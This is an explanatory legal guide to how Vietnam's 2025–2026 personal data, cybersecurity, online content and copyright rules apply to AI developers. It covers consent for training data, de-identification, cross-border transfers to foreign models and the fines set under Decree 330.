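# Vietnam's personal data, cybersecurity and online content rules as they apply to AI

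## Which rules are in force and who enforces them

Vietnam regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through a single dedicated statute, the AI Law, and a larger body of general rules on personal data, cybersecurity and online content. The general rules matter because almost any AI product collects information about people, runs over the internet or publishes something. The National Assembly, the country's parliament, passes the laws, and the Government then issues decrees that fill in the lists, deadlines and procedures. Between November 2024 and August 2026, the two bodies replaced most of the rules an AI company has to follow. As a result, much of the guidance written before 2026 is out of date.

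The Government can issue a decree without the National Assembly's approval, but where a decree conflicts with a law, the law prevails (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime*, 2025). A company needs to consult both, since the laws leave a great deal to the decrees.

### What replaced what

Vietnam's first general rules on personal data, Decree 13/2023, took effect on 1 July 2023. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025), or PDPL, replaced the decree. The Assembly passed the PDPL on 26 June 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. The Government signed the implementing decree, Decree 356/2025, on 31 December 2025, and it took effect the next day. Together, the PDPL and Decree 356 require an AI developer to have consent or another legal ground for each use of personal data, to classify AI processing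 by level of risk, and to tell people about automated processing and how the algorithm works. Consents that companies had already obtained in compliance with Decree 13 remain valid, as do impact assessments (files describing how a company uses personal data, the risks and the safeguards) that the authorities had already received.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the *Law on Cybersecurity 2025, No. 116/2025/QH15* (2025) on 10 December 2025. It has been in force since 1 July 2026 and replaced both the 2018 Cybersecurity Law and the 2015 Law on Network Information Security. It requires operators of online services to verify people who register accounts, give user information to the police on request and remove unlawful content. It also bans anyone from unlawfully using AI to fake another person's image or voice.

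The main implementing text is the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026), dated 19 August 2026, seven weeks after the law took effect. According to Vietnam News's *Việt Nam issues new cybersecurity rules for domestic, foreign businesses* (2026), operators must authenticate accounts with a Vietnamese mobile number. If a user doesn't have one, operators must use a personal identification number or another lawful electronic method. Only verified accounts may post or use interactive functions.

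Decree 147/2024 replaced Decree 72/2013 as the decree governing internet services. The Government issued it on 9 November 2024, and it took effect on 25 December 2024. Conventus Law (2024) described more than 200 pages of rules on social networks, app stores, online games, hosting and cross-border services. An AI operator whose product falls into one of those categories must register with or notify the authorities, monitor for illegal content and authenticate users.

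Decree 147 may be amended. On 13 July 2026 the Authority of Broadcasting and Electronic Information, which administers the decree, opened a consultation on amending it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* (2026), which files the draft under requirements for local operations. The culture ministry held a workshop on the draft ten days later, Báo Văn Hóa reported in *Cách tiếp cận mới trong quản trị không gian số* (2026). One change would require owners of accounts, pages and groups with a million or more followers or members to give the authorities their contact details. It was still a proposal on 10 September, according to the newspaper Báo Đại Đoàn Kết in *Đề xuất phải gửi thông tin liên hệ tới cơ quan* (2026). Operators should work from the 2024 text and check whether the Government has since signed the amendment.

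The AI Law (Law 134/2025) has applied since March 2026 and places duties on developers and operators of AI systems, whether or not they handle personal data. Decree 330/2026, which was issued and took effect on 19 August 2026, sets the fines that authorities can impose for cybersecurity and personal data violations.

### The terms in the data rules

The PDPL defines personal data as information, digital or otherwise, that identifies a specific person or helps to identify one. A voice recording or device log qualifies if someone could work out from it whose it is. The law still covers personal data after it is encrypted. It stops applying once a company has de-identified the data, which means altering or removing enough that the result neither identifies a person nor helps to identify one. Reversing de-identification is generally illegal.

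Personal data is either basic or sensitive. Basic data is information used in everyday dealings, such as a name, date of birth or phone number. Sensitive data relates to a person's privacy, so misusing it directly harms someone's lawful rights and interests. The Government lists examples of both in Decree 356, and any information about a specific person that is not sensitive counts as basic.

Shivhare and colleagues note that the list of sensitive data includes bank details and transaction history, location, biometric data, account log-ins, and records of how people behave on social networks and other online services. Because of the last category, a chatbot operator that keeps logs of what its users do probably holds sensitive data, even if it never asks them for anything intimate.

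The classification also affects which companies are exempt from some duties. Small enterprises and start-ups may choose not to carry out the processing impact assessment or appoint data protection staff for five years from January 2026. They lose that option if they directly process sensitive data, provide data processing services or handle the data of a large number of people. Few AI start-ups with real users will avoid all three conditions.

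A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf under a contract. If a bank decides to build an assistant from its customers' messages and hires a contractor to clean and label them on its instructions, the bank is the controller and the contractor is the processor. If the bank does the work itself, it is a "personal data controlling and processing party" under the PDPL and has both sets of duties.

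Consent is the normal legal basis for processing personal data. Under Article 9, it is valid only if the person gives it voluntarily and knows which data the company will process, for what purpose, who the controller is, and their own rights and obligations. Each purpose needs separate consent, and a company may not make consent to one purpose a condition of another. Silence never counts as consent. Under Decree 356, a person can consent in writing, in a recorded call, by text message or email, or by switching on a technical setting.

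A company can process personal data without consent in a few situations, such as emergencies, crime prevention, the work of state agencies and the performance of an agreement with the person concerned. Shivhare and colleagues point out that Vietnam has no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" ground in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, on which European companies rely heavily. Article 19 of the PDPL does let a company process data to protect its own legitimate interests, but only when this is a necessary response to someone infringing them, and the company has to prove that it is. This exception might cover fraud detection but would hardly cover general product development.

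### When a foreign company has to comply

All of these rules can apply to a company with no office in Vietnam, though each legal instrument has a different test for when it applies.

Whether Vietnam's personal data law (PDPL) applies to a foreign organisation depends mostly on whose data it processes. The law covers foreign organisations in Vietnam, and those abroad that are directly involved in processing the data of Vietnamese citizens. It also protects people of Vietnamese origin with undetermined nationality who live in the country and hold an identity certificate. A Singaporean firm with no Vietnamese presence is therefore covered when it processes a Vietnamese customer's data, but not a French tourist's. The position of Vietnamese citizens who live abroad is somewhat unclear. Shivhare and colleagues seem to read the residence condition as applying to citizens too, but the wording ties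 it more naturally to people of undetermined nationality. A cautious company will assume that the law protects Vietnamese citizens wherever they live.

The 2025 Cybersecurity Law places its main duties for online businesses on domestic and foreign enterprises that provide services on telecommunications networks, services on the internet or "value-added services in cyberspace" in Vietnam. The Government's Decree 333 defines a user in Vietnam as anyone using such services within the country, whatever their nationality. The definitions of the services refer to telecommunications law and do not mention AI. A chatbot with user accounts looks like an internet service on any ordinary reading, but a developer that only supplies a model to other businesses has a better argument that it is not covered.

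Decree 147 also covers foreign organisations that take part directly in providing internet services, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners in *Vietnam introduces additional requirements relating to provision of information and internet services* (2024). Its heavier duties begin when a cross-border provider rents data storage in Vietnam or receives at least 100,000 visits a month from the country for six months running, according to Conventus Law. Domestic social networks need a licence once they reach a tenth of that traffic or 1,000 regular users a month.

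Fining a company with no local assets is difficult, and the Government has other ways to put pressure on foreign companies. Bach Duong (2026) reported in *Vietnam to block non-compliant foreign digital platforms* that Decree 327/2026, another decree under the 2025 Cybersecurity Law, provides for blocking access to foreign systems. The authorities will block a system if its owner refuses to remove illegal content, withholds data from investigators, processes Vietnamese citizens' data unlawfully or ignores the rules on local offices and storage. They can also request the suspension of payment accounts that receive money from illegal activity. For a foreign AI service that earns money in Vietnam, a block is probably a larger threat than a fine.

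### Which ministry does what

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, leads on both personal data and cybersecurity. One of its agencies receives companies' impact assessments, and its cybersecurity officers can demand user information within 24 hours, or three hours in an emergency. The Ministry of National Defence has the same role for military matters.

The Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for the AI Law. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism is responsible for copyright and Decree 147. The National Assembly last amended the law governing copyright at the end of 2025, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. A company that trains a model on scraped news articles, some of them about private individuals, could answer to three ministries over a single dataset.

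A wider range of officials can impose fines. Senior officials of the science, culture and trade ministries can impose the maximum fines in Decree 330 within their own fields, as can the chairs of provincial People's Committees, the local executive bodies. The chair of a commune, the lowest tier of local government, can impose up to half the maximum fine for a data violation. A company may therefore receive a complaint from local officials rather than from Hanoi.

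### How Decree 330 sets fines

The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) lists the fines for cybersecurity violations as they apply to individuals, and organisations pay double. It lists the fines for personal data violations as they apply to organisations, and individuals pay half. A company would therefore pay VND 100 million for a cybersecurity violation listed at VND 50 million, but VND 50 million for a personal data violation listed at the same amount.

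The ceilings are far apart as well:

| Violation | Ceiling for an organisation | Ceiling for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | VND 200 million | VND 100 million |
| Buying or selling personal data | 10 times the proceeds | Half the organisation's ceiling |
| Unlawful transfer of personal data abroad | 5% of the previous year's revenue | Half the organisation's ceiling |
| Other personal data violations | VND 3 billion | VND 1.5 billion |

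The maximum fine for selling personal data is ten times the proceeds or VND 3 billion, whichever is higher. For an unlawful transfer, it is 5% of revenue or VND 3 billion, whichever is higher. The proportional figures therefore apply only when proceeds exceed VND 300 million or revenue exceeds VND 60 billion. A company with revenue of VND 1 trillion could be fined up to VND 50 billion for an unlawful transfer. Article 7 does not limit the calculation to revenue earned in Vietnam, so multinationals will want to clarify which revenue counts.

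Proceeds are also gross, so a company may not deduct costs. For a sale, they are the full value of the transaction. If a company unlawfully collected, used or transferred data without selling it, they are all the revenue from the business activity that used the data. The tenfold ceiling covers only buying and selling, so the revenue measure probably matters most when an authority orders a company to give up its profits.

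Besides fining a company, the authorities can punish certain violations by suspending its operations or taking away its licence for between one and 24 months. The licences at risk include those for social networks and the certificate that Decree 356 requires of businesses providing personal data processing services, which include using personal data in AI. Officials can also order a company to delete data it obtained unlawfully, surrender software or apologise in public. A month's suspension would harm a large platform much more than a cybersecurity fine of VND 200 million.

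Decree 330 and Decree 174/2026 both set fines. Tilleke & Gibbins's *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026) describes Decree 330 as the enforcement framework for the PDPL, the 2025 Cybersecurity Law and the decrees under them. Decree 174/2026, in force since 1 July 2026, punishes the misuse of social media. SGGP's *Vietnam to hike fines for social media violations under new decree* (2026) puts the fine for sharing false or defamatory information at VND 20 million to 30 million. If both decrees cover an act, Decree 330 applies when officials decide that the violation falls under cybersecurity or data protection. Officials apply the older fines to violations committed before 19 August 2026, unless Decree 330 is more lenient.

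### Which instruments govern which activity

Most AI activities fall under several instruments at once, and the duties can be in tension. For example, operators must verify their users, but Article 29 of the PDPL bars social media and online communication services from asking for a photo or video of an identity document to authenticate an account. These services can still ask for the number on the card.

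| Activity | Main instruments |
|---|---|
| Training a model | PDPL and Decree 356 for personal data; AI Law; copyright law for protected works |
| Transferring data abroad | PDPL and Decree 356; Law on Data; 2025 Cybersecurity Law and Decree 333 for data that must stay in Vietnam |
| Publishing output | 2025 Cybersecurity Law with Decrees 327 and 333; Decree 147; AI Law |
| Verifying identity | 2025 Cybersecurity Law and Decree 333; Decree 147; PDPL and Decree 356 for the data collected |

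## Using personal data to train an AI system

A company may train a model on personal data in Vietnam, but it usually needs the consent of the people in the dataset, and consent they gave for another purpose is rarely enough.

The AI Law does little to change that. It defines a developer as anyone who builds or trains a model, or only tests or fine-tunes part of one, as long as they directly control the technical method, the training data or the model's parameters (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025). This broad definition includes a retailer that fine-tunes an open model on its own customer records. But most of the law's detailed duties apply to systems that are entering the market or already in use, as Tran Manh Hung and Alex Do of the law firm BMVN note in Vietnam Investment Review's *Artificial intelligence training policy must be clear* (2026). A developer has to check the data and copyright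 rules to find out whether training itself is lawful.

### What the AI provisions add

Article 30 of the PDPL covers AI alongside big data, blockchain, virtual worlds and cloud computing. Much of it repeats general duties, such as processing data only for the correct purpose and within the necessary scope. The main addition is that companies must classify AI processing by risk and choose safeguards to match. The article doesn't define the risk levels, so developers have to work out and document their own. Companies must also build in access controls and respect "Vietnamese ethical standards and cultural traditions", which is hard to turn into an engineering requirement.

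Article 10 of the Vietnamese Government's *Decree 356/2025/ND-CP implementation of Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025) entitles organisations to use personal data to research and develop AI systems, provided that they comply with the data protection rules. Because of this condition, every ordinary duty, including consent, still applies, so the article does not by itself give developers a legal basis for training. Tran and Do also think the condition "carries the legal weight".

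Article 10 requires companies to tell people more than the general duties do. Companies must notify people of automated processing, explain how the algorithm works and how it affects their rights, and offer a way to opt out. They must also assess their compliance at least once a year. The opt-out does not replace consent, because Article 6 of the decree bans consent by default. A "use my chats for training" setting that is on by default would therefore not count as consent.

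Some developers will also fall under the decree's big data rules in Article 9. These cover large-scale, continuous processing that combines several sources and can analyse behaviour, predict trends or classify users. Fine-tuning once on a single set of records probably doesn't qualify, but a pipeline that keeps adding logs from several products probably does. Developers covered by these rules must use multi-factor authentication, continuously monitor access, and tell people how the system uses their data.

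Article 67 of Decree 330 sets separate fines for AI systems. A company pays VND 20 million to 50 million for skipping the annual assessment, and VND 50 million to 70 million for failing to explain the algorithm, offer an opt-out or classify risk. The fine is VND 70 million to 100 million if the company's system makes automated decisions affecting people's rights without oversight or without allowing requests for human review. Article 10 of Decree 356 doesn't mention human review, so a developer who reads only the data rules will miss this requirement.

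### Whether the dataset contains personal data

Free text is harder to classify than a table of customers. Someone complaining about a late delivery may mention an illness, and health status is sensitive data. A developer therefore has to search the text or assume that any large collection of conversations contains sensitive data. Assuming this is probably safer, and it requires the developer to tell people that the data is sensitive when asking for consent and to have written rules on who may see it.

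Information about a person is still personal data when it is on a public web page, so scraping profiles or forum posts without consent is hard to defend. Article 11 of the PDPL requires consent before collection, and Article 19, which lists the cases where a company needs no consent, has no general exception for public information. A developer could cite Article 16, under which disclosed data must "facilitate access, exploitation, and use" by others, but that article also permits disclosure only for a specific purpose and requires publishers to guard against unauthorised copying.

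### Whether existing consent covers training

The exception to consent that looks most promising for a developer is performing an agreement with the customer. A telephone company's agreement covers reading a customer's complaint, because the company has to read it to answer it, but the company doesn't have to train a model on it. The company could add training to its terms of service and then rely on the exception, but Decree 330 sets a fine of VND 30 million to 50 million for refusing service to people who won't consent to unrelated processing. The exception suits an assistant that adapts to one user at that user's request much better than it suits a general model.

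Most companies will instead want to rely on consent they already have. Tran and Do warn that training a separate model on existing data, such as patient intake records or loan applications, may require fresh consent that nobody sought. A company could argue that improving a service is part of providing it, so customers who agreed to "service improvement" also agreed to training. This argument has some force for a model that only sorts the company's own support tickets, but much less for a chatbot the company plans to sell, because each purpose needs its own consent.

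Article 39 of the PDPL preserves consent given before 2026 for "ongoing" processing, but a training project that began later is a new activity, so the article does not extend the earlier consent to it. The company also has to prove who consented, when and to what, so it makes sense to store that information with each record and filter the dataset by it.

The rules on consent for children's data don't match. The PDPL requires consent from both the child and a legal representative when a company publishes private information about a child aged seven or over. Decree 330 sets a fine of VND 30 million to 50 million for processing such a child's data for any purpose without both consents, unless a statutory exception applies. It sets the same fine for failing to verify a child's age before processing. An education app that wants to train on pupils' answers should get both consents.

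### Whether to de-identify

De-identifying data takes it outside the PDPL, but it is hard to know when a company has done enough because neither the PDPL nor Decree 356 sets a technical threshold. The decree assigns the Ministry of Public Security to draw up technical regulations on de-identification with the Ministry of Science and Technology, and developers should check whether these have been issued. Until they are, a company can only apply the statutory definition. Deleting names from chats that still contain order numbers and addresses would not meet that definition.

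In Decree 356, "anonymisation" means separating the identifying details and storing them securely elsewhere, a different and weaker operation that European lawyers would call pseudonymisation. Since the company can recombine the two parts, it should assume that anonymised data is still personal data.

A company may also need consent to de-identify old records, because the PDPL treats de-identification as a form of processing, which normally requires consent. Article 14 provides for "deletion, destruction, and de-identification" once a company has fulfilled its original purpose, which suggests that it could de-identify a support chat after closing the case without asking again. However, a later clause requires controllers to delete or destroy data in the same situations. The permissive reading seems better, because otherwise the reference to de-identification would have no effect, but a cautious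 company will mention de-identification when it first asks for consent.

Even good de-identification may not keep a developer outside the PDPL, since models sometimes memorise and reproduce their training data. Article 10 of Decree 356 applies data protection measures to an AI system's inferences if they can identify someone or help to do so. Tran and Do argue that a developer who trains a model on lawfully de-identified data can therefore come back under the PDPL if the model reconstructs personal details. They add that the rules don't specify who is accountable when this happens.

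The developer is arguably responsible because it chose the data and could have tested the model for leaks. But the company operating the model decides what to use it for, and only it sees the prompts, so it looks more like the controller of the outputs. The PDPL's definitions favour splitting responsibility, with the developer responsible for the dataset and the operator for the use of the model. Contracts between them should cover leaks explicitly.

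Re-identifying people is a separate offence, punishable by a fine of VND 50 million to 60 million and an order to destroy the results. Decree 330 requires intent for the related offence of recovering deleted data but doesn't mention intent for re-identification, so accident may not be a defence. The PDPL also has no express exception for testing one's own safeguards. A developer that attacks its own model to check whether it reveals names may therefore be breaking the law, even though the test is sensible. Planting invented records in the training data and testing for those instead avoids the problem.

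### What to file, and who can skip it

A controller must send the Ministry of Public Security a processing impact assessment within 60 days of starting to process personal data. The assessment must describe the purposes, types of data, data flows, consent process, deletion policy, security measures and risks, and include the relevant contracts. The ministry's data protection agency has 15 days to decide whether the assessment is satisfactory and can give the controller 30 days to complete it.

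A company makes one assessment for its whole period of operation and then updates it, so an established business doesn't need a separate assessment for each model. But training is a new purpose and belongs in the next six-monthly update. If the company is also moving into a new line of business, such as selling AI services, it has ten days to update the assessment. Training on a foreign cloud generally also requires a transfer impact assessment.

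Contractors that clean or label data should prepare their own files. The PDPL leaves the details to their agreement with the controller, but lawyers from Tilleke & Gibbins read the rules as requiring processors to submit them too (Lexology, *Data Protection & Privacy*, 2026). The fine for failing to prepare or submit a file is VND 20 million to 30 million. If the company never prepared one, officials can also order it to stop processing until it prepares one and the agency confirms it, which could delay a product launch for weeks.

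Small enterprises and start-ups have relief from the assessment until 2031, and household businesses and micro-enterprises have the same relief with no end date. A business in either group loses the relief once it reaches a "large number" of people, which Decree 356 sets at 100,000. That total is cumulative, so it doesn't fall when customers leave. The relief doesn't cover consent, deletion or the AI duties, so a two-person start-up still has to explain its algorithm.

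A business also loses the relief if it directly processes sensitive data or provides data processing services. Under Decree 356, those services include automated processing with AI, so a start-up that trains models on its clients' customer data will probably lose the relief and need a certificate from the ministry. To get one, it must be an organisation established under Vietnamese law, have at least three qualified data protection staff, and put a Vietnamese citizen living permanently in the country in charge of processing. Operating without the certificate carries a fine of VND 50 million to 80 million. A company that trains only on its own customers' data for its own use has a good argument that it isn't providing a service.

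### Withdrawal and deletion after training

Decree 356 sets short deadlines for dealing with requests:

| Request | First reply | Completion by the company | If a processor or third party must act | One possible extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw consent or stop processing | 2 working days | 15 days | 20 days | Up to 15 days |
| Delete data | 2 working days | 20 days | 30 days | Up to 20 days |

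A controller faces a fine of VND 30 million to 40 million for missing the completion deadline, and VND 50 million to 70 million for deliberately continuing to process the data.

It is fairly clear that the company must remove the person's records from the dataset and keep them out of later training runs. But no provision of the PDPL or Decree 356 settles whether it must also change or destroy a model already trained on them.

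Developers can reasonably argue that a customer's withdrawal of consent doesn't require them to change a model already trained on that customer's data. Under Article 10 of the PDPL, withdrawal doesn't affect processing that took place before the request. A model's parameters are numbers that usually don't identify anyone. Article 14 also allows a company that cannot delete data for justifiable reasons to notify the person instead, and removing one customer's influence from a large model can require retraining it.

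The opposing argument starts from the definition of personal data, which isn't limited to any particular form, so a company whose model can reproduce a customer's address arguably still has that address. The right to deletion is also separate from the right to withdraw, and the rule protecting earlier processing mentions only withdrawal and restriction. This argument is strong if someone can show that the model reproduces their data, but weak if they know only that it was in the training set.

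Officials may be able to take a model from a company without settling the question. Decree 330 allows them to confiscate the "means" used in several violations, and its general list of remedies includes taking back programs and software. Whether a trained model counts is untested. A developer can reduce its legal risk by filtering outputs, recording why it cannot remove a person's data from the current model, and leaving that data out when it trains the next one.

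### Scraped and copyrighted material

Copyright law applies separately from personal data rules. A developer doesn't gain the right to copy a news article by removing the personal data in it, or the consent of the people in the story by getting a licence from the publisher.

The amended Intellectual Property Law took effect on 1 April 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Copyright in AI era*. Its exception for AI training, which Creative First quotes in English, allows the use of lawfully published and publicly accessible text and data if this doesn't unreasonably affect the rights holder's interests. The exception doesn't distinguish between commercial and non-commercial training.

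The Vietnamese Government's implementing decree, *Decree 134/2026/ND-CP* (2026), limits the exception for AI training to non-commercial purposes. Tran and Do criticised this limit in the draft, but the final text kept it. The developer must also have lawful access to the material and may not break technical protection. The model's outputs must not replace the original works in the market or compete unfairly with them. The Government issued the decree on 6 April, and it took effect three days later.

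Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam redefining copyright for AI* (2026), by Tran, Do and two colleagues, describes the decree as narrower than the policy behind the law. Since a law prevails over a conflicting decree, a commercial developer might argue that the decree's limit is invalid. But the exception itself requires users of copyrighted text to comply with the Government's regulations, so the Government can reply that it was filling in the conditions as the National Assembly asked. A company would be taking a large risk if it built a product that depended on the limit being invalid.

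The rules are less clear when a research model becomes a product. Under Article 37c of the decree, anyone who trains a system on protected material and then exploits it commercially must pay royalties "from the time of use". This suggests that a university could train a model under the exception and commercialise it later if it pays royalties. A company that intended to sell the model from the start can rely less on this reading and should get licences. Baker McKenzie expects further guidance on how royalties will work.

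Tran and Do also object that nobody can verify the condition on outputs during training, because the model's outputs are not yet known. Rights holders can opt out by reserving their works through machine-readable notices or the websites of collective management organisations, but a reservation has no effect on training that meets all the conditions of the exception. The opt-out therefore mostly warns off developers who already needed permission.

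Developers must also keep their training data and technical records for inspection. This can conflict with the PDPL, which requires them to delete personal data once it has served its purpose. The PDPL's storage rule allows exceptions where the law provides otherwise, but it is simpler to remove personal data before training so that the archive contains none. Decree 341 has set higher administrative penalties for infringement since 15 February 2026 (Diễn đàn Doanh nghiệp, 2026).

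### A worked example

Suppose 6,000 customers agreed that a firm could use their support chats to resolve their problems. The firm then trains a chatbot on the chats without asking them again. The size of its fine depends heavily on which violation the officials cite.

| What officials find | Article of Decree 330 | Fine for the firm | Order to delete data | Order to surrender proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
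| It used the chats beyond the agreed purpose | 39(1)(a) | VND 20–40 million | Yes | Yes |
| It processed the chats without consent | 43(1)(a) | VND 30–50 million | Yes | No |
| It built the dataset from chats another company transferred to it, for a purpose customers hadn't agreed to | 48(2) | VND 50–80 million | Yes | Yes |
| It unlawfully used technical means to collect basic data from 5,000 or more people | 48(3)(d) | VND 500–800 million | Yes | No |

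Article 39 fits these facts best. Article 48(2) covers using data for purposes other than those people consented to, but only when the data came from a transfer. It would apply if the firm had obtained the chats from a partner.

The fine under Article 48(3) concerns how the firm obtained the data and is at least 12 times as high as the fine under Article 39. If customers knowingly typed their messages into a support window and agreed to their storage, the collection was lawful, even if the firm later misused the data. If the firm had scraped the same conversations from another company's forum, it would face the higher fine. The top bracket begins at 1,000 people for sensitive data, so a medical helpline would reach it much sooner.

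It is unclear which fine applies to a firm whose support chat window never asked for proper consent. Article 48(1) sets a fine of only VND 30 million to 50 million for collecting basic data without consent, and Article 48 doesn't define the "technological or technical measures" that trigger the higher fine. The higher fine is probably meant for scrapers, hidden trackers and similar tools, because if any technology in the ordinary sense counted, including a chat window, the lower fine would hardly ever apply online.

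For a successful product, losing the proceeds may matter more than the fine. If the chatbot had earned VND 2 billion, an order under Article 39 could take all of it, which is 50 times the maximum fine for that violation. The decree does not provide for such an order under Article 48(3), so a violation under that article could cost the firm less overall, even though the fine is much larger.

The firm could have avoided most of this by properly de-identifying the chats before training. If an engineer later matched the de-identified conversations back to customers, the firm would face the separate fine of VND 50 million to 60 million for re-identification. Officials have one year from the end of a violation to impose a fine, and that year does not start while the firm is still training on the chats.

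## Classifying data, sending it abroad and storing it in Vietnam

To send personal data out of Vietnam, a company needs the customer's consent, a contract with the recipient and an assessment that it files with the Ministry of Public Security, but it usually doesn't need government permission. Separate rules require Vietnamese companies to keep some user data on servers in the country. Those rules don't ban a second copy abroad, so a company can comply with both sets.

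### What counts as a transfer

Under Decree 356, a company makes a cross-border transfer if it moves data stored in Vietnam to servers abroad or to a foreign provider's cloud service, sends data to a recipient overseas, or processes data collected in Vietnam on a platform outside the country. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Decree Implementing the Law on Personal Data Protection Passed* sets out these three situations in English.

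Suppose a Hanoi retailer sends each customer's message to a language model hosted in the United States, which drafts a reply. Sending each message is a transfer, even if the model's provider deletes it within seconds, because the definition has no minimum quantity or storage time. The retailer could avoid the transfer by running a downloadable model on a server in Vietnam. It could also de-identify the messages first, though that is hard to do well with free text.

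Other arrangements are less clear. The decree's phrase about foreign providers' cloud services doesn't specify where the servers are, so read literally it would cover a data centre that a foreign provider ran in Hanoi. That seems odd for a rule about crossing borders, but a company relying on a narrower reading that excludes servers in Vietnam should get the ministry's view in writing. The definition also doesn't mention remote access, such as an engineer in Singapore reading logs stored in Vietnam. It is safer to treat this as a transfer, since the engineer receives the data abroad.

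It can also be unclear who is sending the data. The PDPL waives the assessment when people send their own data abroad, for example by using an offshore company's service, according to Conventus Law's *Aligning Business Practices For Compliance With Vietnam's New Personal Data Protection Regulations*. That describes someone who types a question into a foreign chatbot, but not the retailer, which passes on other people's messages. If the retailer's app connected the customer's phone directly to the foreign model, the retailer could argue that the customer was the sender, but the argument would be weak because the retailer chose the recipient and designed the connection.

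### Classifying the dataset

A company should first separate basic from sensitive data, because some data needs approval before it leaves the country. Article 7 of the Government of Vietnam's *Nghị định số 356/2025/NĐ-CP* (2025), the official Vietnamese text of Decree 356, requires anyone transferring sensitive data to encrypt and anonymise it and to physically secure the equipment. The retailer could meet the decree's definition of anonymisation by replacing names with codes before sending a message and restoring them in the reply. Article 12 requires companies to encrypt all personal data in the cloud, in storage and in transit.

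The 2024 Data Law adds a second classification, based on how much the data matters to the state. "Essential data" could affect areas such as national defence, foreign affairs, the economy or public health, and "core data" affects them directly. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 165/2025/ND-CP detail the Law on Data* (2025) sets out the procedures, and the Prime Minister's Decision 20/2025 lists the data in each class. If a dataset of personal data falls into either class, the owner must complete further procedures before transferring it, including getting prior approval, as Conventus Law explains.

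A shop's support chats are unlikely to reach that level. A developer working with national health records or a telephone company's location data should check the list before sending anything to a foreign model. Such companies don't need a second impact assessment if they have prepared one under Decree 356, but they shouldn't assume that this also removes the need for approval.

### Which transfers are exempt

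The PDPL exempts state agencies acting within their powers and organisations that store their own employees' data in the cloud, as well as people sending their own data. Decree 356 adds several exemptions:

- journalism and media work
- data that someone has already lawfully made public
- emergencies that threaten life, health or property
- cross-border management of staff under internal rules and labour agreements
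- contracts and procedures for international transport, logistics, payments, remittances, hotels, visas and scholarships

These exemptions remove the need for an assessment but generally not the need for consent. A developer who sends lawfully published profiles to a foreign server may not have to file anything, but still needs a legal basis for using them in training. The exemptions also depend on the purpose of the transfer. A travel assistant can send a guest's name to a hotel in Bangkok without an assessment, but sending the whole conversation to an American model for analysis serves a different purpose.

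The PDPL's relief for micro-enterprises applies to the processing impact assessment, although Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam's Personal Data Protection* describes them as exempt from "impact assessments" in general. A start-up that uses a foreign model should assume that it still has to file an impact assessment for the transfer.

### Consent, contract and filing

The customer must agree to the purpose of the transfer and know that the data is going abroad, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. A line about "trusted technology partners" in a privacy policy would probably not be enough.

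The contract must cover the purpose and legal basis of the transfer, the people and types of data involved, how long processing may last and when the recipient must delete the data. It must also assign responsibility for security, customers' rights and dealing with violations. If the recipient is a cloud company, the contract must describe the data flows and require compliance with Vietnamese data protection law. A small firm can rarely negotiate these terms with a large AI provider, so it should check the provider's standard terms before building a product on its service.

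The Government of Vietnam lists the fines for mistakes at each stage in Article 56 of Decree 330:

| Step | Deadline | Fine for an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain consent, give notice and sign the contract | Before the transfer | VND 50–100 million |
| Prepare the transfer impact assessment | By the time the transfer takes place | VND 30–50 million |
| Submit it to the ministry's data protection agency | Within 60 days of the first transfer | VND 30–50 million |
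| Complete a deficient file | Within 30 days of the agency's request | VND 30–50 million |
| Update the file | Every six months if anything has changed | VND 30–50 million |

The agency has 15 days to review the file, as it does for a processing impact assessment. The company must also give the agency contact details for the person responsible for data protection at the recipient, and must control whether the recipient passes the data on. That control matters for AI services because the company selling access to a model may run it on another company's servers.

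A company must submit an update straight away when it restructures or closes, changes its data protection service provider, or changes its business in a way that affects its data processing. Replacing one AI provider with another isn't one of these events, so the company can normally report it in the next six-monthly update. But it needs the new contract, and any new consent and notice, in place before the first message goes to the new provider.

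### Why most filings fall short

An unnamed compliance expert at the ministry's Cyber Security and High-Tech Crime Prevention Department said that fewer than 20% of transfer assessments meet the required standard, according to the news aggregator Index.vn (2026). Index.vn doesn't give the number of files or the period they cover, so the figure is best treated as an official's estimate.

The expert said that foreign-invested companies generally file their assessments, but that the quality is poor because companies treat the assessment as a formality. This is probably partly right. Conventus Law notes that the new forms require a map of data flows and diagrams of the systems involved, which a company cannot produce without studying its own operations. But if four out of five files fail, the instructions are probably also part of the problem. The expert said that many companies can't tell what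 to change even after receiving written comments.

A deficient file doesn't automatically stop a transfer. Under Article 56, officials can order a company that never prepared or submitted a file to stop transferring data until the agency confirms its file, but the article doesn't provide for such an order when a company corrects its file late. The consequences are worse for a company that needs the ministry's certificate for data processing services because, as Rajah & Tann Asia note, it must first obtain compliance results for its assessments. A rejected file could therefore prevent it from offering those services.

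### What a leak after a faulty transfer costs

Suppose a firm with revenue of VND 400 billion in Vietnam last year sent customer records to a foreign AI provider without preparing an assessment, and the records of 250,000 Vietnamese citizens leaked. Article 56 sets the fine at 2% to 3% of that revenue, or VND 8 billion to 12 billion.

| Vietnamese citizens affected | Share of revenue | Fixed fine if the percentage gives less than VND 3 billion |
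|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to under 100,000 | 1–2% | VND 200–500 million |
| 100,000 to under 1 million | 2–3% | VND 500 million–1 billion |
| 1 million or more | 3–5% | VND 1–3 billion |

The fine is based on all revenue from the Vietnamese market in the previous financial year. The general ceiling in Article 7 isn't limited to Vietnamese revenue, but officials calculate the fine under Article 56, so a multinational's sales outside Vietnam should not count.

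The fixed fines create a large jump in penalties. In the middle band, a firm with revenue of VND 99 billion would pay at most VND 1 billion, because 3% of its revenue is just under the VND 3 billion threshold. A firm with revenue of VND 150 billion would pay at least VND 3 billion. For revenue between VND 100 billion and VND 150 billion, the percentage range falls on both sides of that threshold, and the decree doesn't specify which fine applies.

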